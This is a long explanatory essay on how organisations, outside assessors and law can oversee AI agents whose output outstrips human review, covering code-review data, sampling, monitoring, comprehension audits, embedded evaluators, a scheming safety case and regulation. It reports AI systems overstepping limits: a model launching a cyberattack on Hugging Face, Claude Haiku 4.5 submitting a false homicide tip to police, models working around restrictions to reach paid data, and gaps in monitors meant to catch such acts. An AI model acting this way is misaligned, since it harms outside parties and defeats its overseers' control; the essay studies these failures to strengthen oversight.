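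Tomašev and colleagues propose basing the response to a failure on whether the failed part of the job is reversible. If it is, software can automatically give that part to another agent. If it is irreversible and critical, the system should stop at once or call a person.

OpenAI used its authority to stop on a much larger scale in July. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some training after its AI launched a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

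The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, because researchers had found other uses for the processors. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

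A company can therefore halt one project without leaving much equipment idle, although measuring computing time doesn't capture what the company loses by delaying Astra itself. Stopping one model may also do little to slow the company's research as a whole. A small firm with one agent and one urgent job has fewer ways to rearrange its work. Its engineer needs permission to stop the agent at night without first finding a manager, and assurance that she won't be penalized for a false alarm.

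## What happens when machines produce more than staff can review?

The forecasting firm's engineer may have full authority to stop an agent at night, but she can use that authority only if she notices a problem. Noticing problems takes time, and a firm can add agents much faster than it can add reviewers.

Suppose a person needs a fifth of a working day to review eight hours of an agent's work. At OpenAI's mid-August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, review would take 3.1 × 0.2 = 62% of each person's time. If the company then doubled its agents, review would take 124%. Even staff who did nothing but review would fall behind by about a quarter of a day every day, and after 20 working days each would have a backlog that would take nearly five days to review.

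If a person can spend a share s of each day on review, and each agent-workday takes c days to review, that person can cover at most s/c agent-workdays per day. Someone who has half the day for review and needs a fifth of a day per agent-workday can cover 2.5, which is less than OpenAI's ratio. The fifth of a day is an assumption, and an agent-workday measures running time, not how much there is to read. But whatever the true figure, a firm that doubles its agents has to halve the time each review takes to keep checking the same share of their work. Otherwise finished work waits in a queue, or people leave some of it unchecked.

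### What a sample can show

A firm that can't check everything can check a random sample. If a share q of the items is defective, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one defective item is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one defective item. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 items, whether the agents produced fifty thousand items or five million. This assumes the reviewer recognises every defect she sees. If she recognises only 60%, she needs to review 498 items to have the same 95% chance of finding one. For a defect that affects one item in 10,000, even a perfect reviewer would need to check about 30,000.

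Checking a sample also measures a problem without fixing most of it. If 100 of 10,000 code changes are defective, checking 299 at random will find about three and leave 97 in use. The firm learns that its process lets defects through, but still has to find out why. It can find more defects by checking where they are likely. If half of them are in the riskiest 1,000 changes, 299 checks there would find about 15. This depends on knowing which changes are risky, so the firm should keep part of the sample random to catch defects in changes nobody thought were risky.

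### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and AI had written about 90% of them. The researchers estimate that AI accounted for between a 1.5-fold increase and the whole doubling, because part of the rise occurred among all developers at once and could have had other causes.

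The total number of changes grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and an AI reviewer checked 84%, up from about 19%. The table applies the researchers' percentages to every 1,000 changes the company used to produce.

| What people did with a change | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
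| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approved it without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Did not review it | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, and the extra work went through with an approval but no comments, or with no human review.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues compared code changes from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with changes from late 2025 to mid-2026. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as on changes in general in early 2024. But contributors who showed signs of using AI were submitting about three times as much code. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the total number of comments had hardly changed (3.02 × 0.36 = 1.09). This estimate is rough because the figures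 cover somewhat different groups, but it fits what happened at the company, where reviewers gave about as much attention as before and spread it over far more code.

Comments per line also fell on changes with no detectable AI use, to 46% of the earlier rate. Some of those changes probably involved AI that left no trace, and overstretched reviewers may have had less time for everything. The changes that received the least review came from 42 accounts that use automation to submit at least 300 changes in a quarter. People other than the submitter formally reviewed fewer than 30% of these changes, down from about half.

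### Do stable revert rates show that review is adequate?

When a change causes trouble, programmers can revert it, which restores the old code. At the company, the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly while output doubled. A manager could conclude that the missing human reviews hadn't been catching much.

That may be partly true, but someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change. Suppose 2% of changes are defective and people notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is then 1%. If the defect rate doubles to 4% and people notice only a quarter of the defects, the revert rate is still 1%. The revert rate alone therefore can't show whether defects have increased, and people are likely to notice a smaller share of the defects when they read less of the code.

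Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and AI makes repairs easy to write. In a breakdown by type of work, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They can't tell whether those fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Output also rose steeply in early 2026 and the data end in April, so slow-acting faults had little time to appear.

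The researchers also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project than a new feature. Together with the revert rate, this is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. We can infer little from it about whether the code will be harder to maintain in two years, or whether one of the 990 changes that nobody reviewed contains a rare and serious fault.

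### Where the extra work goes

Other developers may be handling the extra code by releasing little of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

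The researchers explain the shrinkage with a model in which code and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. In the standard formula for such a model, with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, output relative to its old level is:

[½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

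C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, each relative to its old level. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by 26%. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output.

Review and deciding what is worth releasing are both human stages that could be holding releases back, and the study can't separate their effects. More releases would not necessarily have been better. In four large app stores, the study found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

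### Responsible for work that nobody has read

An organisation can assign responsibility for work much faster than anyone can understand it. Anthropic has reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development. Bodkin and colleagues point out that "leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The person can do all of this, they note, without understanding the result. They quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

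If such work goes wrong, the person who approved it is an easy target for blame. Bodkin and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for the position of someone accountable for a system they can't understand or control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Managers can make this worse by rewarding only output. The software company's target counted merged changes, so a reviewer who spent a morning questioning one change slowed progress toward it. She would feel that pressure even when she was alert and had only a few changes to approve. AI-written changes already took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, as He and colleagues recommend, would at least reward careful reviewing as well as output.

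Companies now use AI reviewers to check much of what staff cannot. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic runs one on every proposed code change. When one model checks another, both can miss the same faults, and this becomes an organisational problem once people stop reading the code too. If a person still reads some of the code that the AI reviewer passed, the company can discover that the reviewer overlooks a kind of fault. Otherwise, the model writing the code can keep making the same mistake and the reviewer can keep missing it, with every change recorded as having passed review.

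### Knowledge that nobody picks up

Junior staff have traditionally learned to judge code by writing flawed code and having someone correct it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that people learn less when an assistant writes the code. If so, juniors will need more help now and be poorer reviewers later. Scientific American reports that some engineers already end up helping colleagues who have generated incomplete software with AI.

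Colleagues may also be teaching each other less. At OpenAI, the internal channels where researchers asked for help went quiet as they turned to agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Attendance at teams' office hours fell, and one team stopped holding them. Experts are interrupted much less, but they used to learn from the questions which parts of the system confused people, and newcomers who asked might learn something they hadn't known to ask about. Nobody has measured how much of this knowledge organisations lose, so the drop in questions is worth investigating but doesn't prove harm.

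### Two months to notice a false tip

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how, on 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

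The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the event. The company published its account on 9 October, 83 days after the event, along with cases in which Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach paid data. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

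If staff sample one run in every 100, a single bad run has a 99% chance of going unread, and a recurring fault will happen about 100 times on average before anyone reads an example. Reading every run isn't feasible either. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to look for earlier tests in which models had reached the open internet by mistake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading those transcripts at one minute each would take about 4,000 people working full time for a year.

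Software can scan more output than staff can review, but it finds only what people have set it to look for. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new detector that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Filling in a form on a website the model had permission to visit falls into neither category. OpenAI has also had trouble noticing what its agents do. In September, it confirmed that some of them had spent two months posting on a German wiki.

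### Holding back output

One remedy is to produce less until oversight catches up, as OpenAI did when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The company used the pause to extend monitoring and test its research environments for weaknesses. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones.

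The new monitoring uses detectors that need little compute to check a model's internal activity at every step, and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators that need more. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In an overloaded review queue, by contrast, a change tends to go through unless somebody finds a reason to object.

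Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that doubles its agents can keep up by buying twice as much monitoring, but people still have to review the alerts. If a monitor covers 100,000 runs a day, wrongly flags one in 1,000, and each false alarm takes half an hour to resolve, six people will spend their whole day on false alarms.

Restricting a single model may only shift the work to others, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. A firm short of review time would have to limit the work itself. It could, for example, stop agents from starting new tasks while more than 20 changes are waiting for review. That would keep the queue short enough that reviewers aren't pushed into approving changes unread. But it would also leave some agents idle, and a firm with impatient customers or fast competitors will be tempted to raise the limit instead of hiring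 another reviewer.

### Measuring the gap

To set a sensible limit, managers need to know how much oversight they have. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for companies that automate AI research, including the number of researchers, how they divide their time, how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what agents have permission to do. Staff time is the measure most relevant to review capacity. Neither the share of projects led by Claude nor a ratio of agent-workdays shows how many hours people spend managing agents. Chan and colleagues suggest time-tracking software, which would provide a measured value of c to replace the one assumed in the calculation at the start.

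Chan and colleagues also propose retrospectives on missed defects, in which a company works out how serious each fault was, how long it went unnoticed, and which people and programs had reviewed the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 21% of changes now get a human comment. The comments would look valuable if those changes produced only 5% of the faults found later, but would seem to have prevented nothing if the share were 21%. The comparison is imperfect because people tend to comment on harder changes, and a retrospective can examine only the faults that somebody eventually found. Chan and colleagues rate this the most laborious of their measures of oversight, but retrospectives are one of the few ways to learn whether review works. A small firm could begin with its ten worst faults of the year.

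### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't tell from such measures when to stop. They propose comprehension audits to determine this. An independent auditor picks a piece of finished research or software and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain it in a meeting of up to about ninety minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. How deeply they must understand the work depends on the subject.

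| Tier | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the work was done | Thorough answers from at least one person on every important point |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | A good grasp and signs of proper care |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally | No more than the field as a whole understands |

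The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. One critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the team must stop developing that piece of work, and the company must pause the release of anything that depends on it until the team can show that it understands the work. If failures are repeated, the whole unit loses its authority to release, and the company must withdraw anything it has already released based on that work. A team that won't meet in time is also put on hold, even if it is busy.

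The audits use the same sampling formula as for defects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Fairly few audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they will usually miss one careless team. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit.

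No company has tried this proposal. Auditors might be too lenient, especially if they depend on the company for access, and teams might cram. A team that thoroughly understands a bad experiment can also pass, because the grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. The proposal's main attraction is that people who must be able to explain whatever they release can't release much more than they can understand, however many agents they run. This ties output to comprehension more directly than a cap on the number of changes would.

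The forecasting firm could do this on a small scale. Once a month, a colleague would pick one change the engineer had accepted and ask her how it works, how she knows and what happens when it fails. If she couldn't answer, the firm would go back to the old code until she could.

### Does anyone need to read every line?

None of these remedies requires people to read everything, and there is a good case that they shouldn't try. People weren't reading everything even before the software company set its target. They left 11% of changes unreviewed and approved another half without comment. A reviewer who gives every line equal attention also spends most of her day on code that could do little harm, which leaves less time for riskier code.

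Chan and colleagues compare AI agents to high-level programming languages. A program called a compiler translates code in these languages into instructions for the machine. Programmers have given up reading those instructions almost entirely, which lets them write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. Compilers do have bugs, but they are rare.

A coding agent is less like a compiler than it seems. A compiler translates source code that already specifies what the program should do, and huge numbers of users have tested its translations. Requests to an agent are written in ordinary English and leave many choices open, such as whether a day with 0.1 mm of rain counts as dry. The agent makes those choices, and they may appear only in the code. People can stop reading the code line by line only if they have another way to find out which choices the agent made and to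 test the ones that matter.

The engineer might review the agent's 400 files by reading every line of the code that issues storm warnings and relying on tests written beforehand for most of the rest. She might also ask the agent to list its choices, and check the list against a random sample of files. She would still need to be able to explain the new cloud method before any farmer depended on it.

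## What can outside assessors and the law add?

The farmers who buy the firm's forecasts can't attend the meeting where a colleague asks the engineer to explain her cloud method. If the firm tells them that a qualified person oversees its agent, they have to take its word for it. The public has the same problem with the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Each company writes the account of its own oversight, chooses the evidence, and profits if it concludes that work can continue.

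*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that developers' safety assessments need outside review because people favour evidence for what they already believe and developers have conflicting incentives. Both problems can distort an assessment even when nobody lies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. The review may have caught some mistakes, but it adds little independent assurance because Claude is both Anthropic's product and the subject of the assessment.

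Outside assessors need access to a company's internal models and procedures, because much of the risk can't be seen from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. Risk can also come from the procedures around a model, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every place it runs, and assessors can't check those by sending the model questions. Apollo Research's business is testing AI systems, and it wants this access itself, but the argument applies to any outside tester.

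Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators must understand how tests of AI models go wrong. To be independent, they also shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. They need the right to publish as well, because otherwise their findings reach only the company, which already had most of the facts.

### Assessors inside the companies

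In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The next month, Anthropic gave that access to six people from METR. It says they can use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also got company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

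OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of the four have described their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

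| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, as promised | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| Limits on the report | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions and possible delays | Redactions, possible delays and no results about internal-only models |

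Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, and they can read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI may refuse their requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also say whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board hears disputes and receives the unredacted report.

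The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models OpenAI was still developing, so Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented it. If Transluce found a similar problem in a model that OpenAI hadn't released, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. OpenAI says the pilot meets a different commitment, the White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent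 auditors or evaluators.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticises even the broader arrangement at Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Government bank examiners also have more authority than METR, because a bank can't make them leave.

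METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence that it is independent. It doesn't show that METR has any authority over Anthropic, which could still end the arrangement after a report it disliked.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had staff inside the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. METR had got the company to improve its argument, which is useful even when the conclusion stays the same.

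In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

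This is weaker support than a headline about METR agreeing with Anthropic would suggest. Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and several others are that misalignment is unlikely or that safeguards would probably limit the damage. If METR's agreement rests mostly on the models' limits, it weakens whenever Anthropic trains a more capable model. An assessment of July's models is therefore weak evidence about the models of the following summer.

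The review also showed why access matters. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made Jurkovic and colleagues think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they saw only the company's internal report, not its systems or raw data, so they could not check whether it had left out anything else.

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving drew on much more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the important parts, saying they could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

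The written terms did not reliably predict how much the public would see. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any of it, but removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had much better access and Anthropic made heavy redactions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Better access gives an assessor more to report, including more that a company wants to keep from its competitors. One remedy would be to let a second assessor see the same evidence and say whether it supports the first assessor's conclusions.

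A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models, so the filing doesn't show that METR's review had changed the company's mind.

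### A safety case that assumed oversight works

A safety case splits its conclusion into smaller claims, so a reviewer can see where the argument depends on oversight and attack one step at a time. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by secretly pursuing aims its developers hadn't intended. In outline, the argument was:

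1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and also aware of its own situation.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm in this way.

The tests support only the second step. If a model could do severe harm without much stealth, failing a test of stealth would not show that it was safe. To defend the first step, Google DeepMind relied partly on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary supervision is enough to stop all but the most skilled people, a model under similar supervision would need to be as skilled as those people to cause severe harm.

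*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week for three months on the case. Google DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees had worked in the past, which they called an intuitive analogy. They found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data.

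They also found counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Neither incident required stealth. In both, someone had access to an important system and the usual checks failed.

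Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. Both events were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary oversight stops deliberate sabotage. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

The case had other gaps. It didn't define severe harm, and "internal deployment" could have meant use by a small research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also didn't say what would make it out of date, although it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing its argument and setting it out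 unusually clearly, which allowed them to find these faults.

### What Article 14 requires

Outside assessors work at AI companies with the companies' permission, but the law can require oversight whether or not a company wants it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under its second paragraph, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The third paragraph requires oversight to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

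The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies this list to an operator at an electricity company that uses an agent to help keep its grid safe.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | On the electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent handles storms badly, and notice when its results get worse |
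| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that she may accept a bad plan because most plans are good |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "90% safe" is a measured probability or only a score |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Plan the night's supply without it, or reverse a switching order |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | Stop it without leaving part of the network disconnected |

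A fifth paragraph requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, before anyone acts on the match. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

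These clauses cover all four acts of oversight, and the one about halting in a safe state is more careful than a requirement for an off switch. But they describe what overseers should be able to do, and set no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Being aware of automation bias is also much easier than resisting it, since physicians followed planted errors despite hours of training. A provider could satisfy much of Article 14 with good documentation and a well-designed screen, and still sell a system whose mistakes its users can't recognise.

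The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, policing and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Many agents will fall outside these rules. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk because of its intended use, not its ability, so an agent that writes weather forecasts for farmers probably isn't covered, however capable it is. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is on the market. An agent may combine one company's model with another's tools and change its behaviour from task to task. They also find the Act's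 approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

### Laws for the companies that build the models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers based on the models they train. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe their use of outside assessors.

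These companies must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's emergency office every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

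SB 53 sets no minimum standard for internal oversight and doesn't require an outside audit. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can punish the company for not following that framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic in which the critic Nathan Calvin says the company's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also set rules for leading developers, according to METR.

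Courts may set a stricter standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged incidents. The state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety. A judgment could take years, but a ruling on what counts as adequate monitoring would matter to every developer, including those whose frameworks promise very little.

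### Can a human overseer make a bad system look acceptable?

Requiring a human overseer might make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give governments a false sense of security and help them justify using faulty or controversial algorithms. The vendor can say that a person made the decision, the agency can say that it had a safeguard, and the overseer gets the blame.

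In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. That condition protects a defendant only if the judge can tell when the score is wrong.

Green wrote about government algorithms, but the first part of his argument is stronger for systems that outperform their overseers. The second part depends on whether an agency would have bought the system without a human overseer. If not, the requirement has helped put a bad system into use, but if so, even a weak overseer may prevent some harm.

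Speed makes the requirement harder to meet. Knight Capital's program sent about 1,500 orders a second and lost roughly $10 million a minute. At a steady rate, the firm would have lost about $50 million if a supervisor had taken five minutes to notice the problem and press a stop button, even though she had the power to intervene that Article 14 requires.

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts are slower still, and proposes that software check each of an agent's actions against legal limits before the agent takes it. Every agent would be registered to a responsible person, who could lose the right to run it. The checks would be more useful for enforcing clear limits, such as a maximum number of orders per minute, than for deciding whether an unusual order was reasonable. The paper lists testing the scheme on real cases as future work.

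### Proof, layers and licensed verifiers

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification through a democratic process.

Planted errors could supply some of that evidence. Suppose an electricity company wants to show that its operators catch at least 90% of a certain kind of mistake. If it plants 29 and the operators catch them all, the company can be 95% confident of that rate, since operators who catch 90% would catch all 29 about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). Showing a rate of 99% would take 299 planted errors without a miss. The company would have to repeat the test after important updates, and the test works only for mistakes that somebody knows how to make and recognise. A regulator would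 still learn much more from it than from a certificate that the operators had attended a course.

Another reply to Green is that no single person should have to do all the oversight. Gaube and colleagues add a third layer, in which compliance officers enforce laws and contracts, to the layers that correct single results and retrain the system. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct the system's reading of one scan, while a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. Layers help most when they use different evidence. A compliance officer who only confirms that the radiologist signed each form adds paperwork but does not check the system independently.

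Outside verifiers with legal authority could add another layer of oversight. Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers who proposed comprehension audits, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describe one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private organisations to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations, which would compete to develop better methods. The government would check the organisations' results and could revoke their licences.

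This would stop companies from refusing to have a verifier or dismissing every verifier that criticised them, as they can now. It would also help governments that can't hire enough AI experts, a shortage that Gardhouse and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to enforcing the AI Act. But the government would still need enough expertise to notice a bad verifier, and because disasters are rare, it would have little data for judging one.

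Another risk is that verifiers will be lenient with the companies that choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A government could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a common fund.

Whether evaluators should need a licence is already a political question. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensing law would also have to specify who controls redactions. If the company keeps that power, a licensed verifier could see everything and still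 be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusion, as happened to METR in November.
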